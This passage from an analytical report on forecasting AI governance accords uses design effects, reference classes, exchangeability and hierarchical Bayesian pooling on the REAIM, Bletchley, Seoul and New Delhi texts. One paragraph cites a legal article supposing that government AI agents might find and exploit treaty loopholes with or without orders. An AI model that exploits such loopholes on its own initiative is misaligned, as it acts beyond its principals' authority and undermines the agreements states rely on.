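The other states' departures from the REAIM series are harder to explain. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) counts 61 supporters of the Seoul text, and Palayer and Bruun count 63. Excluding the United States, at least 15 to 17 supporters therefore did not continue. The transatlantic tensions that Dawn reported may partly explain this. RSIS mentions fears in the preceding weeks that the United States would annex Greenland.

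The five EU members missing from the A Coruña list are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all on NATO's eastern side, where governments have the most reason to avoid offending Washington. Their absence fits this explanation, but Finland and Romania are also on NATO's eastern side, and both endorsed the text.

The US endorsement of New Delhi is the clearest evidence that the change of administration alone does not explain US decisions on AI agreements. It came about two weeks after the refusal in A Coruña, under the same president and policy. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) dates Michael Kratsios's speech against centralised oversight of AI to the day before the summit adopted the declaration. The administration therefore does not oppose every international text on AI. In September 2026 it also agreed to the dialogue with China.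 In these four decisions since January 2025, the US refused twice and accepted twice.

The texts' content explains more of the difference. The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly "takes note" of projects, and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty, which the United States had demanded at the UN. The A Coruña text was also non-binding, but it included a request that governments share information about how they oversee military AI. A policy of accepting loose cooperation and refusing anything that resembles oversight would account for both decisions, although the administration may have had other reasons.

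The four American memberships in the broad exit count come from two decisions that one administration made under one policy. They count for far less than four observations but more than one, because the New Delhi endorsement shows that the policy did not determine every decision.

The same caution applies when a country stays in its accords. The eight accords that the United States joined before January 2025 and has not left count as little more than one observation, because they all involve one government going through one change of president.

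All three successes in the middle count came before January 2025, and both misses came after it. The new administration itself made one of the missed promises, the exchange with China. The other, on risk thresholds, was made by 27 governments and the EU, and nothing on record shows that the US government blocked it. The evidence doesn't establish that the change of president caused both misses, but it would be optimistic to treat them as unrelated.

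### The design effect

The design effect measures how much shared causes reduce the information in a set of results. Suppose that k accords form a cluster and that ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. If ρ = 0 the outcomes are independent, and if ρ = 1 all the accords in the cluster succeed or fail together. With independent results, the variance of their average is σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of a single result. Correlation raises it to

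(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. It includes k − 1 because each accord is correlated with k − 1 others. Dividing the number of accords by the design effect gives the effective number of accords.

With clusters of four and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 14 accords provide as much information as 14/2.5 = 5.6 independent accords. If all 14 belong to one cluster and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 4.9 and they are equivalent to about 2.9 independent accords.

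| Correlation ρ | Clusters of four | Clusters of seven | One cluster of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Clusters of four describe the list fairly well. Four accords came from the general summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi), and four concern military AI (the three REAIM texts and the Political Declaration). The two American–Chinese deals form a third group. The remaining four (the Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe convention, the Call for Control and the Paris Call) have less in common. With these unequal groups and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 5.9, close to the 5.6 for clusters of four.

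If one cause, such as rivalry between the United States and China, affects all the accords, it is better to treat them as a single cluster. New accords then add very little information, because the effective number of accords in a cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, 100 accords would count as only 3.3 independent ones.

For Question A, the correction applies to the five promises in the middle count. Three come from the general summits and the other two from separate groups. If ρ is between 0.3 and 0.5 among those three, the five results are equivalent to between three and four independent ones. That smaller number should determine the weight of the AI record.

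### Choosing a value for ρ

Five delivery results and no exits are too few to estimate ρ, so the forecaster has to guess it. A correlation is hard to picture, but for yes-or-no outcomes it translates into a more familiar quantity. If each accord has a probability p of failing, the chance that a second accord fails, given that the first one has, is

p + ρ(1 − p).

A forecaster can therefore estimate ρ by asking how much one failure would change expectations for a related accord. The starting rate for Question A implies that 40% of dated promises fail. ρ is 0.3 if a miss at one summit would raise the expected chance of a miss at the next from 40% to 58%, and 0.5 if it would raise that chance to 70%.

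The same formula gives more dramatic results for exits. Suppose a signatory has a 1% chance of leaving any one accord within five years. With a ρ of 0.5, if the United States disowned the REAIM text from Seoul, the chance that it would also disown the Political Declaration would rise from 1% to about 50%. That is plausible for two non-binding texts on military AI, but less so for the Political Declaration and the New Delhi Declaration, which have little in common beyond their signatories. ρ should therefore be lower between groups of accords than within them.

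Older records provide a rough check. G7 members fully complied with their pledges from the 2025 Kananaskis summit in 66% of cases. If the eight members had acted independently, we would expect all eight to have fully kept about 0.7 of the 20 scored pledges. All eight fully kept four. A simple model in which pledges vary in difficulty reproduces that result with ρ of about 0.25.

If the same model is applied to Schmidt's treaty data and every treaty is given the average 29 members, ρ must be about 0.13 to explain why so few treaties account for all the exits. This is probably a little high because some of the clustering comes from differences in treaty size.

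Both estimates measure how similarly different governments behave within one agreement. Accords made by the same governments could be more strongly correlated, so a range of 0.3 to 0.5 within groups is reasonable. This makes the 14 accords equivalent to between 5.6 and 7.4 independent ones. The single-cluster figure of 2.9 is a suitable pessimistic case.

### Why 460 memberships do not solve the problem

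A forecaster can get about 460 rows instead of 14 by counting each state's membership of each accord as a separate case, but the rows are correlated within each state and within each accord. All the American rows depend on decisions in Washington, and all the Bletchley rows depend on what happens to the Bletchley Declaration.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the same S states had joined all A accords. Let ρₛ be the correlation between two rows with the same state, and ρₐ the correlation between two rows with the same accord. In units of the variance of a single row, the variance of the average is approximately

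ρₛ/S + ρₐ/A + (1 − ρₛ − ρₐ)/(S × A).

Adding states shrinks the first and last terms but does not change the middle one. With 33 states, 14 accords and both correlations at 0.2, the 462 rows are worth about 46 independent ones. Doubling the number of states would raise that figure only to 56, and no number of states could raise it above 70. If the 14 accords are worth only 5.6 independent ones, the 462 rows are worth about 23.

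This correction changes the estimates for Question B considerably. The earlier calculation used 900 state-years and a weak prior worth 500. If the effective amount of evidence is a tenth of the apparent amount, the update should use a tenth of the state-years and a tenth of the exits.

| What counts as an exit | Five-year exit rate, uncorrected | Five-year exit rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals and public disavowals only | 0.4% | 0.8% |
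| Adding American, British and Chinese refusals | 3% | 1.5% |
| Adding the other states that dropped out of REAIM | 8% | 2.7% |

All three estimates move back towards the starting rate of 1%. On the strict count, the AI record lowers that rate by at most a fifth of a percentage point.

### Models for crossed memberships

Statistical models can handle both kinds of dependence together. The standard one gives each state and each accord its own adjustment:

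log-odds of exit = μ + uᵢ + vⱼ.

Here μ sets the average exit rate, uᵢ measures how prone state i is to leave accords in general, and vⱼ measures how prone accord j is to lose members. uᵢ and vⱼ are random effects, which means the model treats them as draws from two distributions and estimates the spread of each. The effects are "crossed" because each state belongs to several accords and each accord has several member states.

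With thousands of treaties, this model could distinguish governments that tend to leave agreements from agreements that tend to lose members. It cannot do so with the strict AI record, which contains no exits. Without exits, the fit keeps improving as μ falls, so the estimated exit rate goes to zero. A Bayesian version avoids this by placing priors on μ and the two spreads, but its estimates then mostly reflect those priors. The broad count includes some refusals, but they come from only a few summits, so the estimated spread between accords would be very uncertain.

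Another approach keeps a simple estimate of the rate and corrects only its margin of error. Dyadic-robust standard errors do this for data in which each row is a pair of governments, such as whether Japan and the United States both stayed in an accord. The 45 states on the A Coruña list form 990 such pairs. The method allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a government, such as Japan–United States and Britain–United States. For rows that pair a state with an accord, the equivalent is to cluster the standard errors by both state and accord.

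These corrections need many clusters, and with only 14 accords they tend to produce margins of error that are too narrow. They also estimate uncertainty from the gaps between predicted and actual outcomes, so if no state has exited and the model predicts no exits, every gap is zero and the estimated uncertainty is also zero.

With so few accords, it is simpler and more useful to remove one at a time and see how much the result changes. Without the American–Chinese dialogue, the delivery rate rises from 3 in 5 to 3 in 4. If Bletchley is removed instead, the rate falls to 1 in 3, because Bletchley supplied two of the three successes. Since removing a single accord can lower the rate to 33% or raise it to 75%, the record supports only a small adjustment to the starting rate.

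### The same problem in the historical record

Older treaties share signatories too, and exits from them can spread. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, is an example. When the Dutch government decided to leave in October 2022, Italy had already quit, Poland was in the process of leaving and Spain had announced its departure a week earlier. POLITICO's *The Netherlands to leave embattled Energy Charter Treaty* quotes the Dutch energy minister, Rob Jetten, as wanting to see "how the Netherlands can best align with that". A count of exits would record four cases, although at least one government was partly responding to the others. All four were also EU members with shared climate goals, so a common cause may explain some of the apparent contagion.

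Exits do not always spread. Schmidt notes that South Africa and The Gambia nearly followed Burundi and the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court. After the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, other members reaffirmed their commitment.

Schmidt counts only first exits, which removes clusters within a treaty but not clusters caused by one government leaving several treaties. Each of the first Trump administration's treaty withdrawals, for example, would be a separate entry. Schmidt also finds that after a state leaves a security or economic treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it in other fields too, so accords on different subjects can affect one another.

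The problem is probably worse in arms control. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes the field as military cooperation between "potential enemies", and the same few enemies keep signing the agreements. Washington and Moscow made SALT I, the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and the state of their relationship affected all four. The 128 agreements in the Uppsala database therefore provide less evidence than 128 independent cases would.

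Correcting only the AI record would overstate the strength of the older one. Before any correction, the 14 AI accords make up 10% of the combined evidence. Counting them as 5.6 independent accords while leaving the older agreements at 128 cuts that share to 4%. If the older agreements also come in clusters of four with ρ = 0.5, they count as 51 independent agreements, and the AI share returns to 10%. If they come in clusters of 16 with the same ρ, they count as only 15, and the AI share rises to 27%.

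## Deciding whether AI accords are a class of their own

The older record helps a forecaster only if the agreements in it resemble AI accords in ways that affect the outcome. If AI accords are a class of their own, the 128 arms control agreements and the 612 summit scores provide little evidence about them, even after corrections for age and shared signatories.

### The reference class problem

A forecaster could have used several base rates for the Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds: 62% for G7 pledges, 54% for G20 pledges, about 41% for G20 pledges that name a date, and 57% for dated digital pledges that follow a ministerial meeting. The promise had something in common with each group, and the ministers' failure to keep it is consistent with all four rates.

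Any single event belongs to many classes with different rates, and nothing about the event identifies the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the Bayesian one, and not just the frequency interpretation, as many people think. A forecaster who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts the belief should depend on. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The Seoul promise then has one chance of being kept given that it was a summit pledge and another given that it was a dated one. The two do not conflict, but the forecaster still has to decide which to act on.

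The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rule doesn't settle the matter here, because classes can overlap when neither contains the other, as digital pledges and dated pledges do. Narrowing a class also leaves fewer cases. The narrowest class for a new AI promise is dated promises in AI accords, which has five results.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* is more optimistic about people who make many predictions at once. Statistical tools can then find the groupings that reduce error across the whole set, although they cannot identify the right class for any single case. A forecaster with 14 accords mostly cannot use this approach, because it needs a large set of cases, such as an insurer's million policies.

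### Exchangeability

Statisticians ask a more manageable version of the question. Cases are exchangeable if the forecaster knows of no difference between them that would lead to different expected rates. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the formal definition. Results x₁ to xₙ are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in any order:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π.

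Suppose someone reports that states delivered three promises out of five but does not say which three. A forecaster who regards the promises as exchangeable will consider all ten combinations equally likely. A forecaster who thinks summits are easier to deliver than policy proposals will consider combinations with more summits more likely.

Bernardo's example is a drug trial with several doses, both sexes and several ethnic groups. A scientist would hesitate to call all the patients exchangeable, but could reasonably call those with the same dose, sex and ethnic group exchangeable. The average responses of these smaller groups may then be exchangeable too, in which case the data from each group provide some information about the others.

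The same two levels apply to accords. A forecaster can deny that an AI declaration is exchangeable with a missile treaty and still accept that the delivery rate for AI accords is one more draw from the range of rates found in other fields. The older record then indicates roughly where the AI rate should lie.

Cases can differ and still be exchangeable. In his blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1972 to treating schools as exchangeable because schools obviously differ. Gelman replies that a model can include such differences as predictors, for example by using each school's past results. Missiles and AI models differ too, but the difference matters to a forecast only if it gives a reason to expect a higher or lower rate.

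A reader's comment under the post describes exchangeability as a choice about which information to use. If a forecaster knows only that a document is an international accord, it is exchangeable with every accord on record. After learning that it is non-binding, the forecaster should compare it with other non-binding accords. Another reader warns that exchangeability means ignoring the order of results. A forecaster who treats the five AI promises as exchangeable has decided in advance to ignore that both misses came last.

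### The case for a separate class

Proposals for governing AI often draw on nuclear arms control, and most arguments that AI is different come from critics of that comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several differences between AI and nuclear technology recur in these works.

AI changes faster than institutions can respond, so a limit that takes governments two years to negotiate may describe systems nobody uses by the time it takes effect. This is a reason to expect accords with technical content to lapse sooner or need frequent revision.

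Private companies build the leading AI systems, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. A government can promise that developers will submit their models for testing, but it depends on the developers to do so. Such promises should have a lower delivery rate than promises that officials can carry out themselves.

Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas after the bombing of Hiroshima they agreed about how dangerous nuclear weapons were. A government that signs an accord without believing in the danger has less reason to make sacrifices to keep its word.

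Verification is the most common concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows that an AI system is harmless. Researchers are studying how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept as conclusive.

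*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, adds a problem with no obvious precedent. AI agents working for a government might find and exploit loopholes in an agreement, with or without orders. As a remedy, the article proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a specified treaty, which no earlier technology could do. If other governments could verify that design, AI might make some promises easier to keep.

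### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have the most developed theory of why some technologies are hard to limit through arms control. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limited missiles but not anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables.

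Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on a technology's physical features, how developers build it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert it from civilian to military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can look identical to one that enriches it for bombs. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.

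Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and becomes cheap to adopt. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected state, because inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about trade secrets. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the host's tanks and aircraft.

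An agreement therefore has to provide enough information to detect cheating without exposing too much else. Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | States can limit what inspectors see: warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases) |
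| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections are needed but often acceptable: nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites from 1970 (5 cases) |

The best evidence comes from technologies that moved between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Their space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington demanded inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments signed SALT I.

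Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to limit by treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American officials believed they could identify such weapons themselves. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to approach and repair other satellites, and therefore to sabotage them, while armies and companies came to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II and the INF Treaty during the same years, so hostility between them cannot fully explain the failures.

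Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will resemble civilian ones, and the evidence of their purpose will be inside the software. Armies and businesses will use AI for so many things that governments will be reluctant to let outsiders examine it. They conclude that states may do better to regulate behaviour than to limit capabilities. The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear decisions is a rule about behaviour.

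Applying the theory to AI requires some extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI would often belong with those. The target of an AI accord also matters. Several researchers have proposed limiting the chips used to train large models instead of the software. Large collections of these chips are easier to find than software. However, Hatz notes that they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy once its developer releases it.

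The theory also concerns whether states can agree on limits and what monitoring those limits need, which are different outcomes from the ones in Questions A and B. The 14 AI accords already exist, and none requires inspections or caps what any government may build, so they avoid both problems Vaynman and Volpe describe. Their theory is a strong reason to expect few ambitious AI treaties, but only a weak reason to expect a promised report to be late.

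### The case against a separate class

Few of the features that critics cite are unique to AI. Vaynman and Volpe find that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. Private companies also dominate the chemical industry, as they do AI. Chemical companies lobbied for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but governments still concluded the treaty.

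Biological weapons are the closest parallel. Wan and colleagues note that a state can develop both biological and autonomous weapons with civilian equipment, and can redirect peaceful work to military ends. They add that the major powers that blocked a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention is also the only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone.

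*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the Biological Weapons Convention as lacking formal verification and notoriously violated. Members had nine months from its entry into force in 1975 to destroy their stocks. The Soviet Union instead secretly expanded its weapons programme, as Russia acknowledged in 1992. Yet no state has withdrawn. A coder in 1976 might well have recorded the dated promise as delivered, and would have correctly recorded no withdrawals. Weak verification therefore made breaches easier and records of delivery less reliable, but it did not cause any withdrawals.

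Cyber norms are a non-binding example, and an AI declaration has more in common with them than with a missile treaty. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The technology changes quickly, companies own most of it, and outsiders struggle to identify who is responsible for an attack. Governments still endorse the norms and accuse one another of breaking them.

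These parallels support classifying accords by their form and requirements rather than by subject. Nyarko found that an agreement's legal form was strongly associated with how long it lasted, and Hoffman's team found that enforcement was the only feature with the potential to improve treaties' effects. At the G20, digital pledges had slightly better odds of success than other pledges. On this view, a non-binding AI declaration belongs in the same class as non-binding declarations on other subjects.

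But a treaty's subject may matter too. In Schmidt's data, the gap in exits between human rights and security treaties is about fivefold, larger than Nyarko's 3.3-fold gap between legal forms. Some of the fivefold gap may reflect differences in the treaties' size, age or exit terms.

Under Schmidt's categories, "AI" may also be the wrong subject to classify by. Five of the 14 accords concern military matters, while the Council of Europe convention is a human rights treaty. If subject makes a difference, the AI accords should be split between at least two older classes, which have quite different exit rates, before being grouped into a new one.

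The table combines both sides by listing the expected direction of each difference.

| Difference | Promise of a meeting or report | Promise to restrict or inspect AI | Exit or lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast technical change | Little effect | Lower delivery | More lapses |
| Private developers | Little effect | Lower delivery | Little effect |
| Disagreement about the danger | Slightly lower delivery | Lower delivery | More exits |
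| Difficult verification | Little effect | Lower delivery, but some misses go unrecorded | Unclear, since a state can cheat without leaving |
| AI agents that comply with treaties | Little effect | Higher delivery, if the method works | Unclear |

Most of the expected differences are in the column for restrictions and inspections. AI accords have produced no results there so far, so the case for treating them as a separate class is strongest for accords that do not exist yet.

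### How recent work chooses its precedents

Much of the research on AI agreements concerns these future accords. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty far more demanding than any of the 14 accords. It would require audits of any AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and auditors could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

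Researchers who propose international AI agreements tend to choose the strongest precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) selects the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes because they combine legal duties with technical inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also draws on nuclear and chemical precedents. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and require monitoring of any cluster of more than about 16 advanced chips.

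*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model, on the assumption that signatories would take the risk from AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. In support, the paper cites a 2023 statement on AI risk by leading figures in the field from the United States and China, and argues that any states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share that concern. The second argument is stronger because the people who signed the statement were not committing their governments. But it applies only to states already willing to accept limits, so it does not justify using the nuclear treaty as a precedent for a declaration that imposes none.

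Wan and colleagues cite the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a hopeful precedent for a treaty that does not need the great powers. A coalition of states began negotiating it in 2007, with a two-year deadline and no national vetoes. It has 111 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Lithuania left in March 2025, so even a treaty among willing states can lose a member when the security situation changes.

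These are reasonable ways to look for a design but poor ways to choose a reference class. Someone designing an inspection system should study the best ones, but a forecaster who studied only those would overestimate how well the next accord will do, just as a sample of surviving companies overstates how often new businesses succeed. Hatz finds that researchers use the nuclear analogy mainly to borrow concepts, learn from failures and make ambitious proposals thinkable. These uses don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be similar, and they don't produce a base rate.

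### Checking the older class against the AI record

A forecaster can test whether an older class of treaties fits AI accords by calculating from that class how likely each possible AI result was, then checking whether the actual result was surprising. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check.

*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a small trial of a treatment for spinal arthritis. Eight earlier trials had suggested that about 26% of patients improve on a placebo, which the researchers expressed as a Beta(11,32) prior. In the new trial, one placebo patient in six improved, which fits that prior well. The paper then considers what would follow if four in six had improved. That result would have had a probability of only 4.3% under the prior from the earlier trials, but 14.3% under a flat Beta(1,1) prior. It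 would thus have been 3.3 times as likely if the earlier trials were irrelevant, even though the new trial had only six placebo patients.

The same check works for Question A. The table shows the chance of each result for the five promises in the middle count, under three assumptions. The second column uses a starting rate of exactly 60%. The third allows for uncertainty in that rate with a Beta(6,4) prior, which has a mean of 60% and a central 95% range from 30% to 86%. The last uses a flat prior, as if no older class were relevant.

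| Promises delivered | Rate exactly 60% | Beta(6,4) | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 1 of 5 | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| **3 of 5 (actual)** | **35%** | **28%** | **17%** |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 25% | 17% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 13% | 17% |

The actual result was the most likely one under both versions of the older class. It was about 1.7 times as likely under the Beta(6,4) prior as under the flat one, which is weak evidence that summit pledges are a suitable class.

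The close match between 60% and three in five depends partly on the counting rule, but the results under the other rules are not surprising either. At a delivery rate of 60%, the chance of delivering both promises in the strict count is 36%, and the chance of delivering three or fewer of the eight in the broad count is 17%. The absence of exits is also unsurprising. At an exit rate of 0.2% a year, the expected number of exits in the effective record, after the correction for shared signatories, is about 0.2, and the chance of none is 84%.

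### How often the check would detect a real difference

Passing this check is weak evidence that AI accords resemble the older class, because a record this short would usually pass even if they were quite different. Suppose the older class has a delivery rate of 60% and the true rate for AI accords is 45%. Suppose also that each of the 14 accords produces one independent result, and that the forecaster counts the number delivered as surprising if it falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of what a 60% rate predicts.

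At a rate of 60%, the chance of four or fewer deliveries in 14 is 1.8%, and the chance of five or fewer is 5.8%, so four is the highest number that would be surprising. If the true rate is 45%, four or fewer deliveries will occur only 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the forecaster will see nothing surprising and may conclude that AI accords are like the rest.

Shared signatories weaken the check further, because the 14 accords may provide only as much information as 5.6 independent ones, which the table rounds up to six. The table also includes sample sizes of four and 90. Four is the upper end of how many independent results the five promises in the middle count are worth, and 90 is the number needed for a reasonable chance of detection.

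| Independent results | Number of deliveries that would be surprising | Chance of detection if the true rate is 45% | Chance of detection if the true rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 14 | 0–4, 13 or 14 | 17% | 10% |
| 90 | 44 or fewer, 64 or more | 80% | 83% |

With four independent results and a rate of 60%, the chance of four failures is 2.6%, just above the cut-off, so no outcome could have made the present delivery record fail this test. Reaching 90 independent results would take about 225 accords if they kept arriving in clusters of four with a correlation of 0.5. That would take about 60 years at the rate of the past four years.

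Large differences are easier to detect. With 14 independent results, the forecaster would have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 23%. The check can therefore show that AI accords are failing badly, but not that they are doing moderately worse than other accords.

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues, 2026) describes "test-then-pool", a method for animal experiments in which the researcher keeps every historical group that does not differ significantly from the current one. The small size of the AI record is a serious problem for this method, because almost any historical group would qualify, including unsuitable ones.

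Methods that automatically adjust the influence of old data have a similar weakness. *WOW* (2025), a paper on clinical trials, reviews several that give old data less weight when they conflict with new data. Some detect conflict with a predictive check, and others use the size of the difference between old and new results. The paper gives an example in which such methods still rely too heavily on the conflicting old data.

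### Choosing the classes

Since the results cannot show which class is right, the forecaster has to choose one using features that can be observed in advance. The most useful are the accord's legal form, how much it requires, who has to act, whether outsiders can check the result, and whether there is a deadline. The forecaster should write these down before looking at how the candidate classes performed. Otherwise the forecaster can too easily find a reason to prefer the class that gives the expected answer. The accord's subject belongs on the list only if the forecaster can write down which outcome it should affect and in which direction.

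Two or three reference classes are usually better than one. For a promise to publish a report by a given month, suitable classes are all G7 and G20 pledges, with a base rate of about 60%, and G20 pledges that name a date, with a base rate of about 41%. The gap between these rates is a fair measure of how much the choice of class matters. For exits from the military AI accords, two obvious classes are security treaties and the full UN register. A class whose rate fits the AI record poorly should stay in the forecast unless the mismatch is much larger than five results can usually show.

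The forecaster may still suspect that no older class is suitable. They should express that suspicion as a number before the check, so that the calculation can include it as a weight on a flat prior. Menssen and colleagues describe this weight as a measure of scepticism about the historical data. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, which covers trials of one drug on several diseases, recommends 50% as a default because researchers seldom have strong evidence about whether the groups are comparable. Neuenschwander and colleagues think that choosing from a short list of round values, from 10% to 90%, is precise enough for most purposes.

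A 25% probability that no older class applies is reasonable for a promise to hold a meeting or publish a report, because governments have made many such promises on other subjects and none of the known differences should affect them much. For a promise to restrict AI models or admit inspectors, 50% is more appropriate, because most of the arguments for treating AI separately apply to such promises.

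## Combining the two records into one estimate

After choosing a reference class, the forecaster must decide how many observed AI accords its rate should count as, a number called the prior size, m. This depends less on how many old treaties the class contains than on the between-class variation, τ, which is how much true rates differ between kinds of accord. If governments kept 80% of their promises on trade and 45% on health, a forecaster who knew both figures exactly would still know little about their promises on AI.

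### From between-class variation to prior size

Suppose that each class of accord has its own true delivery rate, and that across classes these rates follow a Beta(a,b) distribution with mean p. The prior size is m = a + b. Menssen and colleagues give the variance of this distribution, which is the square of τ:

τ² = ab / [(a + b)² × (a + b + 1)] = p(1 − p) / (m + 1).

Solving for m gives

m = p(1 − p)/τ² − 1.

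The number of old treaties does not appear in the formula. With the 70% rate from the opening illustration and a τ of 15 percentage points, m is 0.21/0.0225 − 1, or about 8.3. A larger database would make the 70% estimate more precise, but the rate for AI accords could still easily be 15 points above or below it.

The weight on the AI record is n/(n + m), as before. The table compares this weight when m is 8.3 with its value under full merging, where each of the 128 arms control agreements counts as much as one AI accord.

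| AI record | n | Weight when m = 8.3 | Weight under full merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 accords, all independent | 14 | 63% | 10% |
| 14 accords in clusters of four | 5.6 | 40% | 4% |
| 14 accords in a single cluster | 2.9 | 26% | 2% |
| Five promises that have fallen due | 5 | 38% | 4% |
| The same five, corrected for shared signatories | 3.5 | 30% | 3% |

Only the last two rows apply to Question A. An accord counts in n only once one of its promises has fallen due, so the nine accords with no scored promise add nothing to the delivery record, however old they are.

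Schmidt's treaty data show how small m can be. The share of treaties that lost a member ranged from 4% in security to 19% in human rights. Across the four fields, the rates average 10.8% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which gives an m of about 21. The four fields contain about 2,100 treaties, counting some twice, but in an estimate for a treaty in a fifth field they should carry only as much weight as about 21 treaties. The true m may be somewhat higher, because differences in the treaties' ages and sizes exaggerate the differences between fields.

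Adding classes helps more than adding treaties to a class. If the forecaster has large samples from K past classes, the average rate is still uncertain, and the variance for a new class is about τ² × (1 + 1/K). At a rate of 70% and a τ of 15 points, a single past class counts for as much as 3.7 accords at most, however many treaties it contains. Three large classes count for as much as 6 accords, and ten for as much as 7.5.

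Drug researchers face the same limit when they reuse control groups, the patients in earlier trials who did not receive the new drug. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) explains that past patients always count for less than their actual number because trials differ from one another. For the arthritis trial with the Beta(11,32) prior, *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists eight earlier control groups, with 513 patients in total and response rates from 12% to 37%. The prior counts for only 11 + 32 = 43 patients.

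### The hierarchical model

The hierarchical model builds the formula for m into a full estimate. Each past class j has its own true rate θⱼ, and governments delivered yⱼ of its nⱼ promises. The model treats all the θⱼ as draws from one distribution, and the forecaster estimates the mean and spread of that distribution, p and τ, from the past classes. The rate for AI accords is one more draw. Before any AI results, its prior is therefore Beta(pm, (1 − p)m), and after y deliveries in n promises its mean is

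(pm + y) / (m + n).

This method is called partial pooling. If τ is zero, every class has the same rate, m is infinite, and the forecast equals the old rate, provided that rate is well measured. As τ approaches its largest possible value, m falls towards zero and the estimate depends only on the AI record.

Many researchers use log-odds instead of rates because a normal distribution suits log-odds better, so their τ is also in log-odds. Multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives roughly the equivalent in percentage points. At a rate of 60%, for example, a τ of 0.63 in log-odds is about 15 percentage points.

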